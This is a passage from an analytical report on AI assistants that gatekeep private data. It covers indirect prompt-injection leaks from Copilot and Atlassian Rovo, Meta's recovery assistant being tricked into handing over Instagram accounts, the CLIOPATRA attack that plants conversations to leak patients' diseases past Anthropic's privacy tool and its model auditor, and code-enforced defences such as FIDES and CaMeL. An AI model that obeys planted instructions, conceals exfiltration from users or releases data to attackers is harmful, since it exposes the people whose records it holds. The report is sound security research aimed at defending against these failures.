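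Further flaws in Copilot-branded products followed in 2026. In June, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported one that exposed company files and two-factor login codes, which can give access to other accounts. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* described CoSnitch, a chain of flaws found by the security company Varonis. It combined malicious links with false entries in the memory that Copilot keeps between conversations. Microsoft again applied the fix on its own servers. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods, collectively named ReLeak.

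### Atlassian Rovo

Atlassian makes Jira, which companies use to track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. Its assistant, Rovo, can read both. The security company PromptArmor showed that an indirect injection could make Rovo send Jira tickets and Confluence documents to an attacker, again without the user clicking anything. According to PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, the attack worked despite the settings that let an organisation control Rovo's web searches. An administrator could easily have relied on those settings to keep data inside the company.

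*Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, August 2026) reported another flaw, in which a single specially made link could make Rovo send out company data. Atlassian fixed it. As with Copilot, the assistant had legitimate access to the data, and the attacker supplied the text and the destination.

### Instagram account recovery

Meta's case caused real harm. The company had an AI assistant help people who were locked out of their Instagram accounts. The assistant sent password reset links, so it controlled access to everything in an account. It agreed when hackers asked it to use their own email address for someone else's account.

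Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force briefly showed pro-Iranian images. The hackers said they had also taken short account names that could be resold for more than half a million dollars. They said their method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message.

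Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, lists what an intruder could have seen: contact details, dates of birth, posts, direct messages, account activity and linked services. Meta did not know what, if anything, the intruders had read. The direct messages also contained text written by people whose own accounts were secure and who had no part in the recovery process.

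The abuse began around 17 April, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, which drew on a notice filed in Maine. Meta discovered it on 31 May, the day instructions began to spread on Telegram. It disabled the tool that day, cancelled the reset links the tool had issued, and made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity again. Meta notified at least 20,225 people, but SecurityWeek points out that fewer accounts may have been hijacked, because some people who reset their passwords through the tool were the real owners.

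Meta says in its letter that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the address supplied by the requester matched the one on the account. Meta has an interest in clearing its AI product, but its plan to fix the address check before relaunching the tool fits this explanation.

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compared the assistant to human support staff, who are also eager to help and can be tricked. Willison (2026) thought the incident hardly counted as prompt injection and objected to giving a support bot the power to hand over an account in one conversation. Willison's explanation fits the facts better. The hackers had to do very little persuading because nothing behind the assistant would have blocked the request. A better-trained model might have detected the trick, but a working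 address check would have stopped the reset link even if the model had been completely fooled.

### Manipulation or excessive permissions

One way to separate the two causes is to ask whether the leak could have happened without an attacker. EchoLeak required one, since Copilot sent data to an outside server only because of the planted instructions. On Instagram, by Meta's account, the system could have sent a reset link to a stranger simply because a user mistyped their email address. The system's permissions were too wide from the start, and the hackers took advantage of them.

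The distinction affects which repairs work. Training a model to resist manipulation would have made EchoLeak harder to carry out but would not have corrected the missing address check. Narrower permissions help in both cases. Copilot's access was no wider than the employee's, so it broke no access rule by reading a confidential file. But that access was much wider than most questions require, and its breadth determined how much a successful injection could expose. Anyone deploying a gatekeeper must likewise decide how much of an archive the model may search for each request. Willison also points to designs that use code to restrict what an agent can do once it has read untrusted text.

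Some leaks come from faults in the ordinary software around a model, without anyone manipulating the model or deliberately granting access. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to LLM systems, cites a leak in which ChatGPT exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details because of a fault in open-source software that the service depended on. A gatekeeper's archive could be exposed in the same way, however well the model judges requests.

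### How many leaks go unreported

These cases show that the failures seen in laboratory tests also occur in products with paying customers and professional security teams, but not how often. Willison's 17 disclosures over about two years reflect how often researchers found and published flaws. Researchers concentrate on well-known products and rarely publish failed attempts. Copilot's repeated appearances may therefore reflect the attention it attracts as much as its security compared with rivals. EchoLeak's score of 9.3 measures how serious the flaw was, not how likely anyone was to exploit it.

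Successful attacks can also go unnoticed. Reddy and Gujral explain that an EchoLeak victim would have seen at most a broken link or image, and that the email contained hidden instructions for Copilot not to mention it. Customers could hardly have reported a theft they couldn't detect, so the claim that nobody exploited the flaw depends largely on what Microsoft could detect. On Instagram, victims lost control of their accounts, which is much harder to miss, but the abuse still continued for six weeks.

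Even Meta's figure of 20,225 doesn't give an error rate without the number of recovery requests the tool handled, and it leaves out wrongful refusals. The security blog Cybersecguru, quoted by Krebs on Security, said that recovering a locked account could take weeks under the older automated system, and that the assistant was presumably meant to make this easier. When Meta switched the assistant off, it also removed a way for people who really had lost access to recover their accounts. Vulnerability databases record flaws that let the wrong person in, but not cases where owners couldn't get back in.

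## Anthropic Insights: a gatekeeper in use, audited and attacked

Anthropic uses language models to decide what it can reveal about people's conversations with Claude, its AI assistant. Its tool, first named Clio and renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, reads hundreds of thousands of conversations and releases short descriptions of what groups of people were doing. Anthropic has published the design, most of the prompts, the results of an outside audit and three sets of output, and an independent team has attacked a copy. The requesters are researchers, the data subjects are Claude's users, and Anthropic is the operator. Its task is easier than that of the gatekeeper in the Dropbox example, because the tool never has to answer a question about a particular person.

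### From conversations to descriptions

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which announced the tool, compares it to Google Trends, a service that shows what people search for without showing who searched. A paper with the same title by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) gives the full design:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its prompt tells it to leave out names, locations, phone numbers and all proper nouns.
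2. Software turns each answer into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together. Each group is a cluster.
3. Software drops every cluster that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each remaining cluster, along with some from just outside it for contrast. It then writes a title and a two-sentence description, again under instructions to omit private information.
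5. Another model, the auditor, scores each description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). The system removes those that score 1 or 2.

A request for help with a broken dishwasher might end up in a cluster about household repairs, and an analyst would see only the cluster's description and size. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

Only the third stage is a fixed rule that ordinary code enforces. Tamkin and colleagues thought formal guarantees such as differential privacy were difficult to apply to free-text descriptions, so they combined several imperfect layers. If the layers fail independently, two that each miss one private detail in 20 would together miss only one in 400. But if the same details get past both, the second layer adds nothing. Tamkin and colleagues list such correlated failures among the remaining risks.

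The researchers measured the effect of the layers on 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the first model's answers and none of the cluster descriptions. A model did this scoring too. It had classified 98% of 1,237 test descriptions correctly, but the researchers had made the private ones by inserting invented personal details into harmless descriptions. The test therefore showed that the model could recognise a name or an address that didn't belong in a description. In these tests, nobody was trying to get a secret past the layers.

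The protections are also settings that Anthropic can change. When it looks for misuse, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the model auditor, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. In one case this led Anthropic to ban a network of automated accounts that was producing spam for search engines. Tamkin and colleagues disclose this, but users still depend on Anthropic's policy as well as on the system's design.

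### Three outside studies

In February 2026, Anthropic began a pilot that let outsiders use the tool for their own research. Anthropic (2026) believes it was the first AI company to let external researchers run public, independent studies on its usage data. The partners were a Stanford lab studying how people divide work with Claude, an Oxford lab studying how people feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that wanted to know how much time coding agents save.

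Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the procedure. Each partner wrote its own questions and tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final version. Anthropic then ran the study on its own servers, and its staff read every cluster description before handing over the results. The partners received only descriptions and counts, not the conversations themselves. The samples came from April and May 2026 and excluded business customers.

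| Partner | Sample | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | about 250,000 Claude Code conversations | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures exclude one question, for which Anthropic removed all results because it suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. It gave the partners a brief reason for each change.

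The contracts limited Anthropic's right of review to four subjects: user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Otherwise, the partners could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which ran the pilot, also made the final decision on what data to share. A partner who suspected that the team had withheld too much could read the stated reason but not the original cluster. "Research accuracy" is also a broad category, although Anthropic says the corrections it asked for concerned only descriptions of the method.

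Keeping the conversations hidden made the results harder to check, a weakness shared by Gooen's alibi example. The model that answers the questions will do so even when a conversation gives it no basis for an answer. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, the model is asked about users' attitudes to running and concludes that someone dislikes it because they asked for book recommendations. The prompts also encourage the model to describe harmful behaviour in specific terms, so a correct answer given without hedging may end up in a cluster about "overconfidence". Anthropic advises researchers not to use such clusters to estimate how common a harm is. The partners could check answers against the conversations only on WildChat, and some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

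### The Imperial College audit

Before publishing the three sets of clusters, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with the offer of more, to identify a user or otherwise break Anthropic's threat model, its statement of which attackers and harms the system should withstand.

For its threat model, Anthropic takes the "motivated intruder" from the UK's data protection regulator, a competent person who will use any publicly available source to identify someone. Anthropic also assumes that the intruder knows how the tool works and has the most capable AI models. The intruder succeeds by linking a named person to their use of Claude, learning something sensitive about an identifiable person or small group, or exposing an organisation's private plans. Narrowing a cluster down to a few possible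 people can also be enough, depending on the subject. Twenty candidates would matter much more for a cluster about ending a relationship than for one about swimming.

The auditors identified no users and found no violation of the threat model. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the cluster's description kept distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make descriptions less likely to copy phrases. The case suggests that the existing minimum was important for protecting privacy. The model copied specific text into a description that should have been general, and this was harmless mainly because the text came from many people.

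Readers can also use published totals to infer some of what that rule hides. If a cluster of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", anyone can work out that the one missing conversation was "high". Anthropic accepts this as long as it doesn't reveal anything about an identifiable person.

The audit is good evidence about the data Anthropic released but weaker evidence about the tool, because the Imperial auditors worked with finished output from samples Anthropic had already drawn. They therefore could not test what happens when an attacker adds conversations of their own. Anderson's caution about failed penetration exercises also applies here.

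### An attack with planted conversations

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran that test on a copy of the system. They published a first version of the paper in March 2026, and in their version for the NeurIPS conference they also respond to the Imperial audit. Kairouz works at Google, a competitor of Anthropic, and co-authored Urania, an alternative design that the paper compares favourably with Clio.

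The researchers rebuilt the tool from its published prompts and ran it on 1,000 WildChat conversations. They added an invented conversation about a patient and repeated the test for 100 patients. The attacker knows the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to find out which of 47 diseases the patient has. The attacker also knows which models the tool uses, can open accounts and can read the published descriptions.

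The attacker plants conversations that resemble the patient's, so that the software puts them in the same cluster. The size rule then gives little protection, because it counts conversations and accounts, and the attacker controls nearly all of them. The planted conversations also contain indirect injections, which survive the first model's summary and influence the model that writes the description. That description may then mention the patient's disease.

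Some of the information got through the first stage without any help from the attacker. When Claude Haiku 3 ran that stage, 49% of its summaries of patients' conversations still contained the disease and 22% the age. The model's instructions are to leave out personal information "like names, locations, phone numbers, email addresses, and so on", so it is debatable whether mentioning a disease without the patient's name violates them.

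Annamalai and colleagues tried four families of models. In the first version of the attack below, another model reads all the descriptions and, if it finds nothing useful, guesses. In the second, a simple text search looks for the disease, and the attacker answers only if the search finds it.

| Models in the copy | Success when the attacker may guess | Attacker gave an answer without guessing | Those answers that were correct |
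|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

A model that saw only the age, gender and symptom guessed the disease correctly for 22% of patients, so the attack on the Claude version succeeded 17 percentage points more often than guessing. According to the paper's summary, an attacker can extract the medical history from "up to 65%" of chats with nearly 100% precision. The 65% figure matches the Qwen version, but Anthropic wrote the prompts for Claude, and the corresponding figure for Claude is 17%.

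The 22% baseline also depends on how good the guesser is. With one worked example per disease, the guessing model was right 36% of the time. The accuracy of the text-search attack on the Claude version, with guessing allowed, rose from 34% to 44%, so its advantage over guessing alone shrank from 12 points to 8. The cases without guessing are more worrying because the attacker reads the disease in a published description and has good reason to believe it. Even so, 17 correct answers out of 17 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%.

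The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. Against the Claude version, an attacker who knew five symptoms got an answer for 26% of patients when there were 1,000 conversations, 8% when there were 10,000 and 2% when there were 100,000. The 2% was two patients out of 100, and both answers were correct. Each sample in Anthropic's pilot was two and a half times as large as the largest test. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few reliable leaks are a serious failure, because privacy has to hold for everyone, including unusual cases.

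A larger user base also makes the attack harder. In the experiment, the patient's conversation was always in the data. A real attacker would not know whether the target had discussed the illness with Claude, and many other users could share the target's age, gender and symptom, so the description might report a stranger's disease instead. Knowing five symptoms reduces this risk, but an attacker who knew that much could often guess the disease without the description (about 53% of the time in the largest test).

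A second experiment used a secret that nobody could guess. The researchers wrote 100 programming requests, each containing an invented company name and a random 24-character key like those used to access online services. The attacker knew the company name and the type of program. The Claude version revealed the key in 56 cases, and in the other 44 the first model had already left it out. The test favoured the attacker, since each request asked for the key to appear exactly as written. But it weakens the objection that the prompts never prohibited the leaked information, because a company's name is a proper noun.

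### What the model auditor missed

Annamalai and colleagues left the model that checks the finished descriptions out of their main tests. They tested it separately on 163 descriptions, from all four versions, in which the attacker had found the disease. It should have scored these 1 or 2, which would have removed them, but it flagged none and gave 57.7% the top score of 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better in the same role.

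The auditor's stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places, that age and gender are common characteristics, and that the symptoms were general. This is a reasonable answer to its prompt, which asks whether a description could identify someone. One of the prompt's examples gives a score of 5 to a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts because nothing in it points to a particular person. But an attacker who already knows whom a description is about needs only the disease. The auditor's 98% accuracy in the 2024 test is therefore consistent with its complete failure here, because the earlier test concerned identifying details and this one concerned what a reader could add to them. A more capable model with the same prompt would probably make the same mistake.

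Anthropic's staff also read every cluster description in the pilot, and a person might well notice a cluster of patients of one exact age with the same illness. Annamalai and colleagues designed a second attack to get past such readers by making the leaked disease look like part of an ordinary request. Against the Claude version, it yielded answers for 25% of patients, compared with 26% for the first attack. The share of descriptions that mentioned the patient's age, gender or symptoms fell from 100% to about 15%. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers would have caught either attack.

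### Would it work on the real system?

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic. They say Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk. The company was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter restrictions on access.

In its appendix, Anthropic now says that an attack using planted conversations is possible, but that the difficulty is "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what the researchers were asking. The conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic, form a large enough cluster, and get past automated and human review.

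The sampling argument is stronger than it may look. Suppose Anthropic drew its actual sample of 250,000 from an illustrative total of 100 million conversations in the period. The target's conversation would have a 1 in 400 chance of being included, and the attacker could not improve that by planting more conversations. If the attack then worked 2% of the time, as it did among 100,000 conversations, the overall chance of success would be 1 in 20,000. The attacker would also have to plant about 400 conversations for each one that reached the sample.

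Annamalai and colleagues respond that the protection now depends mainly on how impractical it is to insert many conversations, possibly millions. They cite Anthropic's own September 2026 report on misuse to support their claim that malicious actors routinely do this. They also argue that the pilot created a new kind of attacker, a researcher or a researcher's acquaintance who would know the study's design in advance. The audit did not consider this combination.

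Anthropic considers a malicious researcher, but separately from someone who plants conversations. It says that researchers don't run the tool themselves, that staff review their questions, and that a trial on WildChat would expose a suspicious design. None of this would detect a partner who asked a legitimate question and told a friend about it. A partner might also have been able to predict which dates the sample would cover. METR wanted to compare usage before and after the release of a new Claude model, so its sample had to cover dates on both sides of that release.

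Several facts would settle the disagreement:

- the share of all conversations that enters a sample
- the number of accounts one attacker can run before Anthropic detects them
- the minimum cluster size in future studies
- what partners learn about the dates in advance
- how often human reviewers notice a planted cluster

Anthropic could find out all of these. It could also repeat the experiment on the real system, using invented patients in its own test accounts and reviewers who don't know which clusters to look for.

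The available evidence suggests that the pilot itself was at low risk from this attack. Anthropic drew the samples months before announcing the programme, few outsiders could have known about the studies, and the attack rarely worked on large samples. But Anthropic hopes to expand the programme, and more partners would mean more people with advance knowledge. An attacker willing to expose anyone's secrets would also have better odds than one targeting a particular person. Annamalai and colleagues leave such untargeted attacks to future work.

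### A formal limit and its cost

A planted instruction has less effect if the system can't write freely. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT conversations sorts them with five classifiers that each choose from a fixed list of up to 333 labels. OpenAI publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. A planted instruction can't make such a system name a disease that isn't on a list. Annamalai and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that unusual combinations of labels could still single people out, since five lists of 333 labels would allow about four trillion combinations.

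*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), from Google Research, goes further and gives the whole process a differential privacy guarantee. Like Clio, it starts with a model that summarises each conversation. The clustering software then adds noise to the centre of each cluster, so that no single conversation can noticeably move it. The system also adds noise to the cluster sizes before dropping small clusters. For each remaining cluster, a model chooses up to five keywords per sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and code adds noise to the keyword counts. A final model writes the description from the most frequent keywords alone.

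The model that writes the description never sees a conversation or a summary of one. A patient's conversation can influence it only by adding one to the counts of at most five words, and the noise hides changes of that size. The privacy losses of the stages add up:

$$\epsilon_{\text{total}}=\epsilon_{\text{clusters}}+\epsilon_{\text{keywords}}+\epsilon_{\text{sizes}} .$$

If the keyword list comes from private conversations, making it uses additional privacy budget, which was 1 in the experiments. The limit holds whatever the rest of the data contains, including conversations an attacker has planted. It also holds if the models obey injected instructions, because it depends on the noise and the caps in the code.

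The protection makes the results less useful. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified Clio on the same public conversations and measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found.

| Total $\epsilon$, including the keyword list | Topics found |
|---|---|
| no noise | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

Even the strictest setting is weak by the standards of early theoretical work. At an $\epsilon$ of 5, one conversation can make a result about 150 times as likely, and at 17 the factor is 24 million. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strictest. Rare topics probably disappear first, although Liu and colleagues could not determine which topics were missing.

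The surviving descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio described the conversation as "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania described it as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A model acting as judge nevertheless preferred Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of their quality, since both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the judge scored them separately. Liu and colleagues suspect that the lost detail would bother human judges more.

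The Urania paper's own leakage test found only a small difference between Urania and the simplified Clio. The test measured how well a detector could tell from the output whether one sensitive conversation had been among 100. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. With 200 runs, that gap could easily be luck, so the case for Urania rests more on the proof than on this experiment.

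In a harder test, Annamalai and colleagues attacked a simplified Urania whose keyword list included every disease, with $\epsilon$ set to 25 and 50. At 25, the attacker's answers were right 48% of the time with the Claude models, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise sometimes puts an unrelated disease into the description, so the attacker can't tell a real leak from a false one. At 50, the answers were right 65% of the time with Claude and always right with Qwen. Even an $\epsilon$ of 25 allows the target's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 72 billion, so the formal guarantee is almost meaningless at either setting. The improvement at 25 came from noise that happened to confuse this particular attack.

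Much stronger settings are possible with enough data. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM…*, used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. They kept the total $\epsilon$ for all their aggregate statistics at or below 0.04, and reported on about 800 clusters without looking at any images or individual prompts. Noise large enough to hide a count of 50 barely changes a count of several thousand, so the method best suits questions about common behaviour. At 0.04, the guarantee very tightly limits how much sensitive data the model can reveal, even after a prompt injection. Tucker-Ray and colleagues overstate this when they write that it makes such leaks impossible. Planted conversations could still distort the findings.

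Research on such methods continues. *SHIP* (2026), a newer system that also offers differential privacy, uses Urania as one of its points of comparison.

Urania's guarantee covers single conversations, but a patient may talk to a chatbot about the same illness many times. For ten conversations, the limit on $\epsilon$ is ten times as large. Liu and colleagues call protecting everything one user has written an open problem. The guarantee also applies only to the published descriptions. The company still collects the conversations, and its models process every one that enters the analysis.

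## Designs in which code enforces the release rule

Like Urania, several systems that handle one person's records use ordinary code to limit what information they release, because their designers assume that somebody will eventually fool the model or that it will make a mistake on its own.

### Checking rights before the model reads

In the simplest design, the database checks what the requester may see before the model sees anything. Let $P(r)$ be the set of records that requester $r$ may read. Software fetches only those records and passes them to the model $M$ with the request $q$, so the answer is

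$$M\big(q,\;P(r)\big).$$

This design is the strict form of Gooen's suggestion that a model should only restrict access further. Even an attacker who controls the model completely gets at most $P(r)$. A looser form lets the model read the whole archive and has code check the answer afterwards. A reworded secret gets past this check, as it does past the output filter in the Swept AI study.

If the Dropbox customer gave the employer permission for the employment records alone, the medical file would be safe, but a letter in the employment records could still reveal the hospital stay. Within $P(r)$, the customer still depends on the model's judgement. The design also can't release a single fact from a file that the requester may not open, as in Gooen's alibi example, so it gives up part of the reason for having a gatekeeper.

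The guarantee holds only if the permissions behind it are correct. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) addresses web applications whose developers left out a permission check, so that any logged-in user can open other users' records. BACGUARD is a proxy, a program that all requests to the application pass through. It identifies the requester from the login token and the record's owner from the links between database tables, and a fixed rule then compares the two. Writing "I own this" in the request doesn't help a requester, because the proxy looks up ownership in the database.

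BACGUARD consults a model on at most 12% of requests. In the tests, it did so mainly to check whether the application's response contained another user's data. The table shows results for VAmPI, a deliberately vulnerable practice application.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% |
| Conventional web firewall | 40% | 25% |
| One model that judges every request | 83% | 7.9% |
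| BACGUARD | 100% | 0% |

BACGUARD's median decision took about a millisecond, compared with 1.4 seconds for the model that judged everything, and its model fees were about a tenth as high. The model is still a bottleneck under load. When a tenth of 300 simultaneous requests needed the model, the application handled 42 requests per second instead of 232.

The perfect score covers few distinct attacks. The 150 attacks on VAmPI were five scenarios, each repeated 30 times, and the six main test applications had 14 scenarios between them. A standard policy engine with the same ownership facts made equally good decisions about incoming requests. The model accounted for one of the 14 successes, which involved a leak visible only in the application's response. Most of the protection therefore came from accurate ownership records, and if those records are wrong, BACGUARD will enforce the error.

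People may also have permission to read records they don't own. In one test application, for example, a mechanic may read a report about a customer's car. In a set of invented cases, a rule that admitted only owners blocked three of five legitimate requests. BACGUARD avoids this by reading the tables that record sharing. When those tables are unclear, it abstains and leaves the decision to further review or to the application, which may be the program whose checks are missing. A family archive probably lacks even a table that records what a cousin may see.

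### Limiting the answer

Code can also restrict the form, length and number of answers. The employer could receive a form with fields for job titles and dates, and code could reject anything that doesn't fit. The leakage bound still allows a manipulated model to encode a little information in such a form. A date within the past 50 years has about 18,000 possible values, so it can carry about 14 bits. A safer design has code copy the dates from the database and lets the model choose only which jobs to include. With five jobs on file, that choice carries at most five bits.

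*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, Microsoft's design for agents, which has similar limits. FIDES ranks types of answer by how much information they can carry. A yes or no ranks below a choice from a list, which ranks below free text. Software forces the model's output into the required type. A policy can then let a yes or no drawn from a suspicious email influence the agent's next action, but block a paragraph from the same email.

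This ranking doesn't account for the number of answers. Two yes-or-no answers together still have the type "yes or no", although they carry two bits, so the number of answers needs a separate cap. Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of their benchmark tests because most of the tasks didn't need them. Enforcing a cap on a requester who returns also requires a record of earlier answers. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system, GAAP, that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks.

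### Labels that travel with the data

Checking the user's access rights is not enough when the answer goes to someone else. In EchoLeak, Copilot read only files that the employee could open, but the data went to an attacker. Information flow control deals with this by labelling data and applying the same labels to everything derived from it.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an assistant to handle unanswered emails. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to know the figures yet, is curious about them. The assistant reads both emails with Alex's rights and might include the figures in its reply to Marco. Under information flow control, each email carries a list of the people who may read it, and a text based on both emails may go only to people on both lists:

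$$\{\text{Alex},\text{Priya}\}\cap\{\text{Alex},\text{Marco}\}=\{\text{Alex}\}.$$

Marco is not in the result, so the software does not send the reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the software could send the reply without anyone's approval. Software can take these lists from the emails' senders and recipients, so nobody has to write them by hand.

Another label records integrity, meaning whether an outsider could have written or altered the data. Anything influenced by untrusted data becomes untrusted too. FIDES then lets an agent take a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if it chose that action based on trusted data.

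Applied naively, this rule would stop most useful work. As soon as the agent read one email from outside, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool or have a separate, quarantined model process the text. The quarantined model has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything even if it follows injected instructions. This split between two models is Willison's "dual LLM" pattern from 2023.

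CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses the same pattern but fixes the plan before any model reads untrusted data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
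3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted text, such as a name or a summary, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model and stores the result in a variable.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code inspects the call, its inputs and their tags, and allows or denies it.

The fixed plan stops an attacker from adding actions, but the attacker can still corrupt the data inside a legitimate action, so the tags are necessary. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the plan is to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. Anyone who can post in the channel could supply a false address. The program would run as written and send the message to the wrong person, unless a policy forbids addresses from untrusted sources.

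*SPA* (2026), which extends such controls across a series of requests, explains that FIDES keeps one combined label for everything its planning model has seen, while CaMeL tags individual values. FIDES can also choose its next step after seeing earlier results. CaMeL's program has to cover the possibilities in advance, because untrusted data can select an existing branch but can't add one.

### A summary of a file with a hidden instruction

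Suppose Alex asks an assistant to summarise a project file and send the summary to Marco. Someone has hidden an instruction in the file to send all of it to an outside address. An ordinary agent reads the file as one stretch of text and may follow the hidden instruction.

In CaMeL, the privileged model receives only Alex's request and writes a program with three steps: read the file, summarise it, and send the summary to Marco. FIDES chooses these steps one at a time, but its planning model receives only a variable name in place of the file. In both systems, the quarantined model reads the file, including the hidden instruction. If that model follows the instruction, the most it can do is write a bad summary.

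Code then labels the summary as untrusted and readable only by the people who may read the file. Before the email goes out, code confirms that Marco's name came from Alex's request. If Marco may read the file, he gets the summary. The outside address gets nothing, because no step in the plan sends anything there.

The hidden instruction can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty. Costa and colleagues point out that a stricter policy could require the message's content to be trusted as well. That would stop the manipulation but also stop the assistant from sending a summary of any untrusted document.

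If Marco may not read the file, the outcome depends on how the policy combines its two rules. One rule checks whether trusted data led to the action, and the other checks whether the recipient may read the content. A policy that requires both will block the email or require Alex's approval. A policy that requires only one of them will send it, on the assumption that Alex meant to share the file. A sample policy that Microsoft publishes for Teams messages allows a message when the context is trusted, without checking who may read it.

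The permissive version protects against an attacker but not against the model's own misjudgement. Suppose Alex asks the assistant to update whoever needs to know, and the assistant, working only from trusted files, wrongly includes Marco. The sample policy would let the message through. Because gatekeepers also release information wrongly when nobody is attacking them, they need the stricter version.

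The protection also depends on the file having the right label. Microsoft and GitHub extended GitHub's connector for AI tools so that it labels files and issues from private repositories as private and trusted. If an employee pasted outside text containing a hidden instruction into such a file, the system would treat the instruction as trusted.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and planted instructions with fixed wording in the data. The undefended agent carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks. FIDES carried out none with its policies switched on, and neither did a simpler agent that used labels and policies but didn't hide anything. The table shows how many of the users' tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

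| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The paper reports that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, meaning the agent in the middle row. Averaged over the four settings, the undefended agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Part of this gap arose because GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary tool calls. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the middle-row agent doubled to 16 percentage points.

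Better models can't recover all of the loss. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the policy exists to prevent. The right action depended on the content of the data in 44% of banking tasks, 43% of Slack tasks and 5% of office tasks. Costa and colleagues did not measure the added running cost, but each question to the quarantined model adds a step and uses more text.

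The guarantee from Costa and colleagues covers only direct copying. If an agent creates a calendar entry only when an email mentions an illness, anyone who can see the calendar learns something about the email, even though the agent copied no text. The researchers chose not to block such indirect flows because that would rule out too many tool calls. Their model also leaves out timing.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports results for CaMeL on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it. The researchers switched off the policies, so these figures measure only the protection from fixing the plan.

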